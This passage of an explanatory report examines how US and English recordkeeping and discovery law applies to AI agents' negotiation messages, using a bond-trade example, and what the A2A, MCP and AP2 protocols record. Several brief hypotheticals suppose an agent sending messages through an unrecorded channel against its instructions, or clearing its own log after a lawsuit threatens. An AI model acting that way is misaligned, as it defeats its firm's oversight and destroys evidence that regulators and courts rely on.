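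By April 2026 the critics were running the SEC, and it rejected its earlier campaign. It said the off-channel cases, along with some cases about crypto firms and the definition of a dealer, had identified "no direct investor harm" and produced no benefit for investors. It said they reflected a misinterpretation of securities law, a poor use of resources and a preference for bringing many cases.

The point about harm is weaker than it sounds, because nobody can check a missing message for fraud. But it does show that the SEC could identify little benefit from the $2.3 billion in penalties beyond the general value of having records. The claim of misinterpretation is harder to accept. In February, a federal judge in the Arete case read the rule as covering business texts, and Choe and Patrone point out that the SEC kept that charge even when it could easily have dropped it. The older settlements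 also stand, since the SEC was still defending its refusal to change Apex's terms when the court ruled in August. The SEC has changed its priorities, but the rule is the same as it was in 2021.

FINRA still enforces its own requirements. According to Choe and Patrone, it fined the broker-dealer Benjamin F. Edwards $750,000 over off-channel messages in January 2026. Morgan Lewis' *Securities Enforcement Roundup* (2026) lists off-channel cases among FINRA's fines for that month. The CFTC has also continued to impose penalties, though Banking Dive describes the recent ones as markedly lower. The SEC's new attitude does not exempt AI agents. *SEC Commissioner Peirce Addresses Industry* (Schmitz, 2026) reports that Peirce told a conference in March that the sweep was an example of what the agency should not do. She also said that firms remain responsible for what their AI agents do.

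### Did employees stop texting?

There is little evidence on whether the penalties reduced off-channel messaging. Regulators' totals count cases and dollars, which don't measure how often employees still use their own phones for business.

The penalties probably led firms to buy archives and hire consultants, but they may have done much less to keep business off personal phones. Qatalyst investigated itself because of the earlier cases and then spent money on better surveillance. SIFMA's complaint that firms now keep far too much also suggests that they became more cautious. But Global Relay reports that the failures at US Bank and Oppenheimer dated back to at least 2019 and were still going on when the CFTC brought its cases. By then, the agency had already imposed more than $1 billion in penalties on other institutions. Banking Dive notes that a recent CFTC penalty against BNY was at least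 the bank's second over off-channel messages, although some of the conduct may predate the first.

### When an agent opens its own connection

None of the settlements described here concerned an AI agent, so any lesson for agents is an inference.

Employees usually went off-channel by using a personal phone, but an agent might do so through a web browser, an email account or another tool that can send messages. Suppose that the A2A connection in the bond trade fails after the fifth message, and the dealer's agent sends its acceptance through a contact form on the adviser's website. The dealer archives everything its agent sends over A2A, but nobody there had thought about contact forms, so it has no copy of the acceptance. That makes the acceptance an off-channel business message. It probably wouldn't help the dealer that no employee had chosen the form, or even that the agent's instructions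 had forbidden using one, just as Qatalyst had forbidden its employees' texts.

A list of banned apps is a poor definition of "off-channel" for agents, because nobody can list every route an agent might use. A firm would be safer treating every connection as off-channel until the firm has arranged to record it.

Messages can also arrive through a channel the firm doesn't record. Qatalyst required employees who received such a message to forward it to the firm promptly, and barred them from giving a customer a substantive reply on the same app. A dealer could similarly instruct its agent to save and decline any suggestion from a counterparty's agent to continue the conversation elsewhere. But the agent may not follow that instruction, just as Qatalyst's employees failed to follow the firm's policies.

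### Building capture into the channel

The firm can control the agent's connections instead of relying on the agent to follow instructions. It could send all of the agent's traffic through a gateway, a server that stores a copy of each message before passing it on, and block every other route. Qatalyst couldn't do this to its employees because they could own private phones and use them for personal messages, whereas an agent on the firm's own servers has no private phone or personal life. Peirce and Uyeda's argument that "people are not perfect and so compliance will not be perfect" is therefore less persuasive for agents, though this is again an inference.

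A gateway can miss some of an agent's communications. If the agent runs on a supplier's servers, the supplier controls the connections. An outside vendor's tool may contact other companies for the agent, and the firm's gateway would record only the request to the vendor. An employee could also set up an agent on a personal account, which would recreate the problem of messages sent from personal phones.

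The dealer would also have to decide what the agent should do if the archive fails. Stopping the agent is safer under the recordkeeping rule, but it could leave the adviser unsure whether it has bought a bond. Letting the agent continue would complete the trade but leave part of it unrecorded.

Gaps should at least be easier to find than they were at Qatalyst, because the dealer can compare its completed trades with its archive. If a sale has no matching negotiation in the archive, either the messages went through another channel or the archive lost them. The comparison would miss any negotiation that ended without a trade.

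### Liability for a lost message or for poor procedures

The SEC held Qatalyst liable both for the missing messages and for inadequate supervision. SIFMA's proposed safe harbor would protect a firm with reasonable policies from liability for missing messages. Again, we can only infer which approach suits agents better.

Strict liability for lost records is easier to defend for AI agents than for employees with phones. The firm chooses the agents' software, connections and archive, so it is well placed to prevent records from being lost. Strict liability also avoids arguments about how important a lost message was.

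The difficulty is volume. If a dealer's agents exchange 10 million messages a year and its archive captures 99.99% of them, the dealer still loses 1,000. If each loss were a violation, every large dealer would always be in breach, and the regulator could penalize whichever one it chose to examine. Peirce and Uyeda's complaint about Qatalyst would then apply to almost every dealer.

A safe harbor that depended on written policies would be too generous. JPMorgan had policies, and its managers ignored them. A policy document is even weaker evidence of compliance for an agent, because compliance depends on whether the software can send a message without storing a copy.

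Treating unrecorded channels and lost messages differently would make more sense. A firm would be strictly liable if it let an agent deal with counterparties over a channel the firm didn't record. On a recorded channel, the regulator would excuse occasional lost messages if the firm tested its archive regularly and promptly reported any gaps. Qatalyst received similar credit for policing and reporting itself, but it learned what that credit was worth only when it settled, whereas a written rule would let firms know beforehand.

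Such an excuse should protect the firm only from the regulator's penalty. If the lost message were the sixth in the bond trade, the dealer and the adviser would still disagree about $10,000, and courts have their own sanctions for lost evidence.

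## What must be preserved and handed over once a lawsuit is likely?

Suppose the dealer insists that the price was 98.60 and the adviser refuses to pay more than 98.40. If they go to court, each firm will want the other's messages and perhaps its agent's instructions. US federal courts have rules on preserving and handing over such records that apply to any business, including the manufacturer and the trucking company whose agents' messages no recordkeeping rule covers. A dispute over a single bond trade would rarely reach federal court, which can normally hear a contract dispute between firms from different states only if more than $75,000 is at stake. So suppose the two firms find the same $10,000 gap in 40 trades, for a total of $400,000.

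### When the duty to preserve begins

A company must start preserving evidence when it can reasonably foresee a lawsuit, which may be well before anyone files one. Kilpatrick's *Discoverability of Generative AI Prompts and Outputs*, a law firm's survey of recent cases, lists typical triggers, such as a subpoena, notice of a suit, or the company's own realization that it may have a claim. A vague complaint isn't enough; *Amended Rule 37(e)* (2017), a review of early decisions about lost data, quotes a court that required more than "an equivocal statement of discontent".

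The two firms would probably notice the first mismatch within a day or two, when their back offices compared confirmations. Firms routinely correct such errors, so one mismatch probably wouldn't trigger the duty to preserve records. A letter from the dealer demanding $400,000 would trigger the recipient's duty. The dealer's duty would begin earlier, at the latest when it decided to make the claim.

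Each firm must then impose a legal hold, which suspends its normal deletion of anything that might be relevant. Lawyers usually do this by writing to the employees who are likely to have evidence. K&L Gates' *Preserving AI-Generated ESI in Anticipation of Litigation* (2026) warns that telling employees not to delete anything may not preserve the data if an AI tool or its supplier keeps overwriting it. When an agent negotiates, the negotiation may not be in any employee's files. The hold has to reach whoever controls the deletion settings on the agent's log, the firm's archive and the supplier's system.

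Courts don't sanction a company for losing electronic data before its duty to preserve that data began. If the manufacturer and its box supplier deleted their agents' messages after a day and had a dispute a month later, a court would not sanction either company for the deletion. Even a dealer that broke Rule 17a-4 by deleting messages early would not automatically face court sanctions, though the SEC could still penalize it. *Amended Rule 37(e)* notes that a separate obligation to keep a record doesn't by itself create a duty to preserve it for litigation.

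### What each firm can demand from the other

Early in the case, the two firms' lawyers must meet and discuss how to preserve data, among other things. Each firm then identifies the documents it may use to support its own case. The other side must request any other documents it wants.

Rule 34 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a party request documents and electronic information in the other side's "possession, custody, or control". The other side normally has 30 days to respond. The rule covers information stored in any medium and makes no exception for software-generated text. Kilpatrick reports that no court has created a special standard for AI material.

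Rule 26 limits these requests to material relevant to a claim or defense, not privileged, and proportional to the case. Judges weigh the money at stake, each side's resources and access to the information, and whether the burden of producing it outweighs the benefit. The 40 bond trades produced 240 messages, which either firm could export in minutes. A demand for every message the adviser's agent sent to any dealer that year would be much harder to justify. Morgan Lewis' *Evolving Discovery Strategies for the AI Era* (2026) likewise predicts that broad, unfocused requests for AI material will fail the proportionality test.

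The dealer would probably ask for the adviser's private instructions, including the ceiling of 98.50. The adviser could object that a contract depends on what the parties told each other, so a limit it never disclosed is irrelevant. That objection has some force, but it fails if the adviser argues that its agent had no authority to pay 98.60, because that defense relies on the ceiling. Even if the adviser doesn't argue this, the ceiling is some evidence of which price the agent was more likely to accept. Commercial secrecy usually justifies restricting who sees a document, but seldom justifies withholding it. Under Rule 26(c), a judge could let the dealer's outside lawyers read the instructions while keeping them from its traders.

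No court appears to have decided whether a party must hand over a negotiating agent's reasoning traces. Under the ordinary test, the adviser's stored traces are electronic information like any other. If the sixth message read "agreed at the last level", the text that the adviser's model produced on receiving it would be highly relevant. The adviser's best objection is proportionality, since traces can be many times longer than the messages and may reveal how the adviser bargains with everyone else. A judge could address that objection by ordering the adviser to produce only the traces that concern the sixth message in each trade. Rule 34 doesn't require a party to produce traces that nobody stored.

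The dealer could also ask to test the adviser's agent, because Rule 34 allows a party to test or sample electronic information as well as copy it. But judges are wary of giving one company direct access to another's systems. The test might also prove little, since a rerun can end at a different price.

### When a message is missing

Rule 37(e) governs electronic information that a party has lost. A court has to answer three questions before it can act under the rule:

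1. Should the party have preserved the information for a lawsuit that it expected or had already joined?
2. Did the party lose it by failing to take reasonable steps?
3. Is it impossible to restore or replace the information through further discovery?

If every answer is yes, the court's powers depend on what else it finds.

| Further finding | What the court may do | In the bond dispute |
|---|---|---|
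| The loss harmed the other side's case (lawyers call this prejudice) | Take measures "no greater than necessary to cure the prejudice" | Bar the dealer's staff from testifying about the wording of a message the dealer lost |
| The party intended to deprive the other side of the information | Presume it was unfavorable, tell the jury that it may or must do so, dismiss the case, or enter judgment against the party | Presume that the lost message confirmed 98.40, after a manager at the dealer wiped the archive |

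The reasonable-steps test is much more lenient toward a careful firm than the SEC was toward Qatalyst. *Amended Rule 37(e)* describes a case in which a company lost a computer's internet history during a routine replacement. The court excused the company and warned against demanding perfection. A dealer that regularly tested its archive but still lost one message in 10,000 would probably avoid sanctions too.

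Even gross negligence doesn't justify the severe sanctions. The drafting committee reasoned that a careless party may lose evidence that would have helped it, so carelessness is weak evidence of what the lost material contained. Deliberate deletion isn't always enough either, because the court must find that the party deleted the information to keep it from the other side. A company that followed a routine deletion policy in good faith would normally lack that intent.

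This requirement is hard to apply to AI agents. Courts attribute to a company the intent of employees acting within the scope of their jobs, but the law does not recognize intent in software. Suppose the dealer's AI agent runs short of storage space and clears its own log after the demand letter arrives. The adviser would probably have to prove that a person at the dealer wanted the log gone, or knew what the agent would do and let it happen for that reason. Without that proof, the court could only cure the prejudice. This conclusion is inferred from the wording of the rule and from cases about people.

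Messages between organizations are easier to replace than internal records because each side has a copy. If the dealer loses the sixth message but the adviser still has it, the adviser's copy can replace the dealer's, and the court would have no reason to impose sanctions as long as both firms accept that copy. But the adviser's copy shows only what arrived. If the firms disagree about whether the dealer sent something different, a judge might well decide that nothing has replaced the dealer's copy. A firm that loses its agent's instructions or reasoning traces can replace them only if its supplier kept them.

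### Google's deleted chats

The best-known findings of intentional loss concern Google, whose internal chat system deleted many one-to-one messages after 24 hours unless an employee turned on a history setting. Google left that choice to employees even when it had a duty to preserve evidence. In Epic Games's lawsuit over Google's app store, Judge James Donato found in 2023 that Google had intended to keep the chats out of the litigation. He later told the jury that it could assume the missing chats would have hurt Google. The jury found against the company, and a federal appeals court upheld the verdict in July 2025. In the US government's cases over search and online advertising, two other judges criticized Google's handling of chats in 2024 and 2025 and ruled against the company, but did not sanction it for the deletions.

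In January 2024 the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department, which enforce US antitrust law, updated their standard preservation letters and document demands to expressly cover collaboration tools and ephemeral messaging (apps that delete messages automatically). Neither agency appears to have withdrawn the new wording. Withdrawal would change little, because the agencies presented the wording as a clarification of duties companies already had.

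An agent platform that deletes conversations every day by default is similar to Google's chat setting. But a firm can usually turn off deletion for all of its agents at once, without relying on thousands of employees to do it chat by chat. The firm would therefore have less excuse than Google for leaving automatic deletion on after receiving a demand letter.

### The order to keep ChatGPT's logs

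The courts in the Google cases considered deletion after it had happened, but a court in a copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to stop deleting records. The *New York Times* and other publishers had sued OpenAI over its use of their articles and wanted the stored record of ChatGPT's answers as evidence. According to Law360's *OpenAI*, the court refused in January 2025 to make OpenAI keep everything, but asked whether the company could separate or anonymize the chats of users who wanted them deleted.

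On May 13, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang went further and ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be ..." (*In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig*, Wang, 2025). The order applied even if a user had requested deletion or a privacy law might require it. OpenAI asked Wang to reconsider, and she refused within days. Maatman, Donoho and Ryan explain in *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* that Wang thought it was too early to judge proportionality and wanted the data kept until the court knew more.

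Bloomberg Government's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025) reports that Wang assured OpenAI at a hearing that the data would not become public and that the order was not permanent. OpenAI still objected in June, arguing in *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation et al* (2025) that the order threatened the privacy of hundreds of millions of users and that no evidence justified its breadth. The district judge, Sidney Stein, left the order in place. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data in IP Suit* (2025) reports that Stein thought it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they were using ChatGPT to infringe copyright.

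The two sides eventually negotiated an agreement, which the court approved in October. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended the duty to keep new logs as of September 26. OpenAI still had to retain what it had already set aside, except for requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. According to Maatman and colleagues, it also had to continue preserving data for accounts listed in an appendix.

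The publishers also demanded 20 million of the chats, which OpenAI opposed in *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025). In January 2026, Stein upheld an order requiring OpenAI to hand over a sample of that size with identifying details removed. The litigation continues, and OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* lists court filings as late as October 2026.

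The preservation order covered both consumer ChatGPT and API content, according to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025). Other companies' software, including their agents, uses OpenAI's models through the API. If a firm's agent negotiated through the API in the summer of 2025, OpenAI may therefore have kept the agent's messages for a lawsuit that had nothing to do with the firm.

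### Logs on a supplier's servers

OpenAI developed ChatGPT and held its logs, but the adviser in the bond trade may only license a model from a supplier. Subject to Inquiry, a blog from the law firm McGuireWoods, suggests that courts might treat licensees differently because licensees may not have "possession, custody, or control" of data inside a supplier's tool. The federal rules don't define that phrase. *Commentary on Rule 34 and Rule 45 "Possession, Custody, or Control"* (2016), from the Sedona Conference, a group of judges and lawyers that studies litigation, called the case law unclear and inconsistent. Its 2024 update, *Possession Custody Control*, notes that federal appeals courts have applied different tests.

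Subject to Inquiry describes control as the legal right or the practical ability to obtain the data. An adviser probably controls its agent's logs under that definition if its contract lets it export them, or if it can get the supplier to pause deletion. Some customers choose a plan under which the supplier keeps nothing. The adviser's position therefore depends largely on a contract it signed long before the dispute.

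Subject to Inquiry reports that many AI platforms delete data within 30 days by default, so there may be little time to save it. If the agents made one of the trades on March 2 and the dealer's demand arrived on March 20, the adviser would have 12 days to save whatever its supplier held. If the demand arrived on April 10, the data would already be gone, but the adviser would have broken no duty unless it should have seen the lawsuit coming earlier.

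Kilpatrick describes a similar problem at the *New York Times*, whose lawyers ordered a hold on the logs of ChatExplorer, an internal tool that staff used to query OpenAI's models. The employee responsible thought the system already kept the logs for a year, but it kept them for only 90 days, and some were lost. The court imposed no sanction because it found the logs irrelevant, so it didn't need to decide whether the employee's mistake was a failure to take reasonable steps. The bond dealer would have a harder time arguing that the lost messages were irrelevant, because the lawsuit would be about them.

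If the two agents exchange messages through a marketplace or relay service, the company that runs it may also have copies. Either firm can subpoena that company under Rule 45, which uses the same test of possession, custody or control. Because the company is neutral, its copy of the sixth message could be better evidence than either firm's own. But a company outside the lawsuit generally has no duty to preserve anything before it receives a subpoena, so the firms' lawyers should ask it early to save the messages. Some services may also be unable to comply with a subpoena, because the federal Stored Communications Act restricts what communications providers can disclose in civil cases. It is unclear whether a relay for agents would count as such a provider. A2A is only a specification, so if the agents connect directly, there may be no intermediary to subpoena.

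### Privilege and chats with AI models

A party can refuse to hand over privileged material. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to seek or give legal advice. The work-product doctrine protects material prepared for litigation. Several courts have considered how these protections apply to people's chats with AI models.

In *United States of America v. Bradley Heppner* (Rakoff, 2026), an executive accused of defrauding investors of more than $150 million used Anthropic's model Claude to write reports on possible defenses after learning that he was a target of the investigation. He later shared the reports with his lawyers. FBI agents seized about 31 documents recording his exchanges with Claude. Judge Jed Rakoff ruled in February that neither attorney-client privilege nor work-product protection applied. The chats weren't privileged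 because Claude isn't a lawyer and because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to disclose users' data to others, so the chats weren't confidential. They weren't work product because Heppner's lawyers hadn't asked for them and they didn't reflect the lawyers' strategy. Rakoff left open whether the answer would differ if a lawyer had told Heppner to use Claude.

A federal court in Colorado took a more protective view in March. K&L Gates reports that *Morgan v. V2X* allows a person without a lawyer to claim work-product protection for material created with an AI model's help. Lewis Silkin's *The duty to preserve documents* (2026) mentions a similar result in Michigan, in *Warner v. Gilbarco*. These rulings fit the wording of Rule 26 more easily, since it protects material prepared for litigation "by or for another party or its representative". Rakoff was deciding a criminal case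 and relied on earlier decisions that emphasized lawyers' thinking. In a civil suit over the bonds, an employee of the adviser who used an AI model to prepare for the case would have a better argument than Heppner did, though courts may disagree on how far that argument extends.

Conversations with an AI chatbot can be used as evidence in court, as they were in *Fortis Advisors v. Krafton*. Krafton, a South Korean game company, had bought a studio and agreed to pay its former owners up to $250 million more if the studio did well. Krafton's chief executive asked ChatGPT for help in avoiding that payment. After a trial, the Delaware Court of Chancery ruled on March 16, 2026, that Krafton had broken the purchase agreement when it removed the studio's leaders. The court used the chats as evidence of how the plan to avoid the payment had developed. *Your Next Litigation Hold Should Cover AI Chat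 Logs* (Wright and Goldberg, 2026) draws the practical lesson that companies should preserve such chats once a lawsuit is likely.

In each of these cases, a person typed questions to an AI model and read the answers, so none concerned an agent acting alone. Krafton is still relevant to the bond trade, because a manager's instructions to an agent could reveal a motive just as the chief executive's chats did. The privilege cases matter less, because an agent that negotiates a bond purchase isn't preparing for litigation or seeking legal advice, and its messages to the dealer were never confidential from the dealer. Privilege is more likely to cover work done after the dispute begins, such as a log analysis that the adviser's lawyers request from an AI model. Even that protection can be lost. Kilpatrick cites a ruling that music publishers who planned to have witnesses testify about an AI-assisted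 investigation had to disclose some of the prompts and outputs behind it.

### Disclosure in England

English law would probably cover the same records, though its rules differ slightly. Lewis Silkin explains that the duty to preserve begins as soon as a party contemplates litigation. A "document" is anything that records information of any description, which is broad enough to include agents' messages, instructions and stored reasoning traces. In the courts that hear most large commercial cases, parties must suspend deletion, notify relevant employees in writing, and take reasonable steps to stop third parties from deleting documents they hold on a party's behalf. This last duty applies more directly to an AI supplier's 30-day deletion than anything in the American rules.

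English judges have drawn adverse inferences, imposed costs and, in serious cases, struck out claims over lost documents. English law has no equivalent of Rule 37(e), which permits an adverse inference only if a party intended to deprive the other side of the evidence. Lewis Silkin knew of no English case on preserving AI records as of August 2026.

### Whether a court would admit the logs

A party that obtains a log in discovery may still be unable to use it at trial. Under the Federal Rules of Evidence, whoever offers the log must first show that it is genuine, for example by describing the system that produced it and showing that the system is accurate. A written certificate from a qualified person can often replace live testimony on this point.

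The rule against hearsay generally excludes out-of-court statements offered to prove that what they assert is true. It should be a small obstacle for the six bond messages. The rule covers only what a person asserts, and courts have often held that machine-generated data falls outside it. An offer or acceptance also has legal effect simply because one party made it to the other, so the adviser wouldn't be offering the message to prove that its contents were true. An entry recording what a manager said when approving the 98.50 ceiling is more clearly hearsay. To be admitted, it would probably have to qualify as a business record, which a judge can exclude if the way the firm made it seems untrustworthy.

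Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would require some machine-generated evidence to meet the reliability standards for expert testimony, even if no expert presented it. The requirement would apply if a human witness would have to be an expert to give the same evidence. That could matter if the adviser offered an AI model's analysis of which firm's log was correct. It would probably not affect a plain record of the messages, since copying a message requires no expert judgment. Under the timetable that the Judicial Conference, the federal courts' policymaking body, gave for proposals published in 2025, the earliest the rule could take effect is December 1, 2027.

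A judge would therefore probably admit both firms' logs of the sixth message. The jury would have to choose between 98.40 and 98.60, and its choice would depend largely on how the two systems had recorded the message.

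## What do the agent communication protocols record today?

The protocols that carry agents' messages leave most of the recording to whoever builds and runs the software. A2A is the most relevant to the bond trade because it is meant for agents with different owners. Google published it in April 2025 and donated it to the Linux Foundation that June, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts open standards for AI agents. A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) announced that A2A joined the Agentic AI Foundation in August 2026. It is unclear how many firms rely on A2A. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) counts more than 150 supporting organizations, but Rijo (2026), in *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*, reports that only 5 of 22 AI firms use it.

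A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* contains the rules for version 1.0. In it, MUST marks an absolute requirement, SHOULD marks a recommendation that developers may depart from for a good reason, and MAY marks an option.

### Finding the dealer's agent

Before the adviser's agent can ask for a price, it has to find the dealer's agent. Any agent that accepts A2A requests must make available an agent card, a short file that describes the agent, lists its skills and explains how to connect to it. The card is often kept at a standard address on the website of the agent's owner.

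The card may omit the agent's owner. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a reference to the protocol's data fields, marks the agent's name, description and version as required, but not the organization that provides it. The owner chooses the version number, and the card has no field for the AI model behind the agent.

The A2A Protocol specification defines a signature for only one A2A document, the card. The dealer MAY sign it, and the adviser's software SHOULD verify at least one signature before trusting the card. To sign the card, the dealer's software puts the contents into a standard form and computes a signature with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that nobody has altered the card. The Agentic AI Foundation notes that A2A's software kits already include functions for signing and checking cards, so developers only have to connect them.

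A signed card could help the adviser prove how the dealer described its agent, but it contains nothing about the price of a bond. The dealer can also replace the card at any time, and the specification does not require anyone to keep old versions. To show what the card contained on the day of the trade, the adviser should save the card, its signature and the public key, since the dealer may have changed all three by the time anyone checks.

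### Identifying the two firms

The dealer's server MUST authenticate every request it receives. The specification allows several methods, including API keys (passwords for software) and digital certificates, and the two firms arrange the credentials separately. Connections MUST be encrypted in production, and the adviser's software SHOULD check the server's certificate.

None of this identifying information has to appear in the messages, because the specification handles identity "at the protocol layer, not within A2A semantics". In practice, the adviser's credential travels in a header alongside the message, and the message itself identifies the sender only by role, "user" for the side making requests and "agent" for the side answering them. A dealer that archived only the messages would have a record of a 98.40 bid from "user", so it also needs to record which firm's credential came with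 each message. It should normally leave the credential itself out of the log, because anyone who read the log could misuse it.

Encryption stops outsiders from reading or changing a message in transit, but it doesn't give the adviser a signed copy it could later show a court.

The credential may also identify only a company's software, not the person who gave the agent its task. Rachel Neriya Schifter of Eon, a cloud data company, describes this problem in the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production*. Eon used A2A to connect parts of its own AI assistant. It would choose A2A again, but it found that the protocol did not carry the identity of the person asking, or enough information about sources for a second person to check an answer. In the bond trade, the same gap would mean that nothing in the exchange identified the manager who approved 98.50.

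A2A has one feature for approvals, which lets an agent pause its work and ask the other side to arrange an authorization, such as a human's consent. But the authorization normally arrives through a separate channel, so the A2A record might show that an agent asked for approval without showing who gave it.

### Six messages in one task

The adviser's agent sends a price request, and its software gives the message an ID. The dealer's agent can answer with a simple message or open a task, which is a unit of work with its own ID and status. A task suits a negotiation better because it can stay open through several rounds. The dealer's agent offers 98.80 and sets the status to "input required". The adviser's agent bids 98.20 under the same task ID, and they continue in this way with an offer of 98.60 and a bid of 98.40.

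These IDs help an auditor because the sender gives each message its own, and the task ID links the messages in the negotiation. But the message format in Google Cloud's reference has no field for a signature or for the time of sending. Developers could add either as optional metadata, though the other firm's software might ignore it. The task's status can include an optional time, but it records when the status changed, not when each message was sent or received. If the adviser claimed to have withdrawn its bid a second before the dealer accepted, each firm would have to rely on its own clock.

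The specification also lets the dealer's agent use message IDs to spot duplicate messages but doesn't require it to. If the connection drops after the bid at 98.40 and the adviser's software sends the bid again, one dealer's agent would ignore the second copy, while another might treat it as a new bid.

A task can also have a history of its messages, but the A2A Protocol specification warns that "not all Messages are guaranteed to be persisted in the Task history". The dealer's agent determines which messages to keep, and the adviser MUST NOT rely on finding them all there unless the firms have separately agreed on this. The opening request for a price could be missing because it came before the task existed. The adviser may also miss updates if it loses its connection and reconnects.

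The specification therefore says that messages "MUST NOT be considered a reliable delivery mechanism for critical information". This is awkward for negotiations, where offers and bids may exist only as messages.

### The acceptance

The dealer's agent should accept the bid in an artifact, an output attached to the task, because messages SHOULD NOT deliver a task's results. The artifact could be a confirmation with the price in a labeled field. Even if the dealer's agent also wrote "agreed at the last level", the confirmation would show 98.40 or 98.60, and the adviser's software could have caught the mismatch immediately.

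But the specification doesn't prescribe what a confirmation should contain. An artifact can be free text, and an agent can accept in a message instead. An artifact's ID must be unique only within its task, so a log needs both the artifact ID and the task ID to identify the confirmation. Artifacts, like messages, have no standard field for a signature.

If the adviser's agent isn't waiting on an open connection, the dealer's server can push the result to a web address the adviser has registered. The dealer's server MUST attempt delivery at least once, and the same update may arrive twice. The adviser's server MUST answer with a success code, which shows that something arrived but isn't a signed receipt for the exact wording.

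Finally, the dealer's server marks the task "completed", which means that the agent has finished its work successfully but doesn't necessarily mean that the two firms have a contract. The adviser can request the task again later, but the server may no longer have it. One of the protocol's standard errors covers a task that is "already completed and purged", and the specification sets no minimum time before purging. Even while the server still has the task, it leaves artifacts out of task lists by default, so an employee who exported a list for the firm's lawyers could miss every confirmation.

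How long the task is stored depends partly on the software library. zerodep's *A2A API Reference* (2026) describes a small library that includes an in-memory task store, which normally loses its contents when the program restarts. Pydantic offers a template for storing tasks with their artifacts and message history, and the developer supplies the storage. With either library, the choice of storage may fall to a developer who doesn't know about Rule 17a-4.

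### What A2A asks firms to log

The specification has only a few lines on audit. Agents SHOULD log security events, such as failed attempts to authenticate, and SHOULD provide "audit trails for sensitive operations". The specification doesn't define "sensitive", though a bond sale presumably qualifies. Agents SHOULD also have "appropriate data retention policies", but the specification doesn't give a retention period. The only MUST about the content of logs prohibits including credentials and personal data unless they are required and properly protected.

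A dealer could therefore follow every mandatory requirement in A2A and still have no copy of the six messages after the trade. If Rule 17a-4 covers those messages, as it probably does, following the protocol would not excuse the dealer's failure to keep them.

A2A Protocol's *Enterprise-Ready Features for A2A Agents*, guidance that predates version 1.0, goes further by recommending that both client and server keep detailed logs, including task IDs and other identifiers that help match entries. This is good advice for the two bond firms, but the guidance doesn't require them to follow it.

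### Why the other firm's agent is opaque

A2A deliberately treats agents as opaque. They work together using declared capabilities and exchanged messages, "without needing to share their internal thoughts, plans, or tool implementations". This lets agents from different makers cooperate even if their software has nothing else in common. It also suits bargaining, where neither firm wants to reveal its limit.

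An auditor at the adviser can therefore see the dealer's card and messages, but not its agent's instructions, memory or tools. For example, the auditor cannot see what the dealer's agent remembered from earlier trades with the adviser. The dealer's agent might also have passed part of the job to a third company's agent without the adviser knowing. The Agentic AI Foundation notes in its walk-through of A2A that the protocol doesn't describe what a vendor's agent calls inside its own process. The capabilities on the card are also only the dealer's account of what its agent can do.

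Opacity doesn't prevent the dealer from logging all of this itself, and a regulator or court may be able to demand it.

Version 1.0 of A2A covers exchanges between two parties and defines no role for a third that watches and keeps an audit trail, according to a2a-testbed's *The Observer Pattern*, one developer's page about testing A2A systems. Firms that want such an observer can set one up themselves with other tools.

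### Calling another firm's server through MCP

The adviser's agent might use MCP to look up recent bond prices by calling a tool on a data vendor's server. Such a call names the tool and usually gives its inputs in labeled fields, which can make it a clearer record than a conversation between two agents. If the dealer sold bonds through an MCP tool with a field for the price, the record would be less likely to contain a phrase like "the last level" in place of a number.

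MCP does little to help keep that record, and its July 28, 2026, version does even less. Earlier versions let a server push its log messages to the client. Model Context Protocol's *Logging* (2026) marks this feature as deprecated, so new software SHOULD NOT adopt it and a later version may remove it. It directs developers instead to a program's ordinary error output or to OpenTelemetry, a set of open monitoring tools. The Model Context Protocol documentation for Python adds that the new version does not replace the feature. Developers probably used it mostly to find faults, so auditors may not miss it much, but it gave vendors a standard way to send log entries to the adviser.

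The July version also removed sessions and their IDs, according to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes*. If the adviser's agent makes ten price look-ups during one negotiation, MCP no longer gives them a shared session ID. A server that needs to connect the calls can issue its own reference, which the agent sends back as an ordinary input.

As with A2A, each firm sees only part of what happened. *MCP Server Observability* (2026) describes a server log that shows a tool call arriving at 14:32 and failing, but not why the agent chose that tool. Likewise, only the adviser's records could show how its agent used the data vendor's prices. The vendor's log may not last long. Tyk's *How to audit Model Context Protocol (MCP) server access and activity logs* warns that many MCP servers run in temporary environments, which lose their console logs on a restart unless the firm sends the logs elsewhere.

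### Signed mandates in AP2

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, comes closer to providing a lasting record of authority. It is based on mandates, which are digitally signed statements of what a user has authorized. In the original design, a shopper who is present signs a cart mandate for exact items at an exact price. A shopper who will be away signs an intent mandate beforehand, limiting what the agent may buy. The payment network receives a separate payment mandate, which shows that an agent was involved.

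Google designed AP2 for payments, so applying it to a bond trade is only an analogy. An intent mandate could show that a particular manager had authorized the agent to pay up to 98.50 and when that permission expired. Anyone with the public key could check the signature, and changing 98.50 to 98.70 would invalidate it. The mandate would therefore be much better evidence than a line in the adviser's own log.

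An intent mandate wouldn't settle which price the agents agreed on. To settle that, the firms would need something like a cart mandate, signed at the final price. An intent mandate would also reveal the adviser's ceiling if the dealer could read it, so the adviser would want to prove that its agent had authority without disclosing the figure. Somebody would also have to keep the signed mandates for them to be useful.

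### What a trace identifier does

Many firms already monitor their software with distributed tracing, which follows a request through several programs. The usual way to connect the programs is W3C Trace Context, a web standard for a short header that travels with each request. A sample record in Archestra's *What a real MCP audit trail for tool calls looks like* contains this one:

`00-4bf92f3577b34da6a3ce929d0e0e4736-00f067aa0ba902b7-01`

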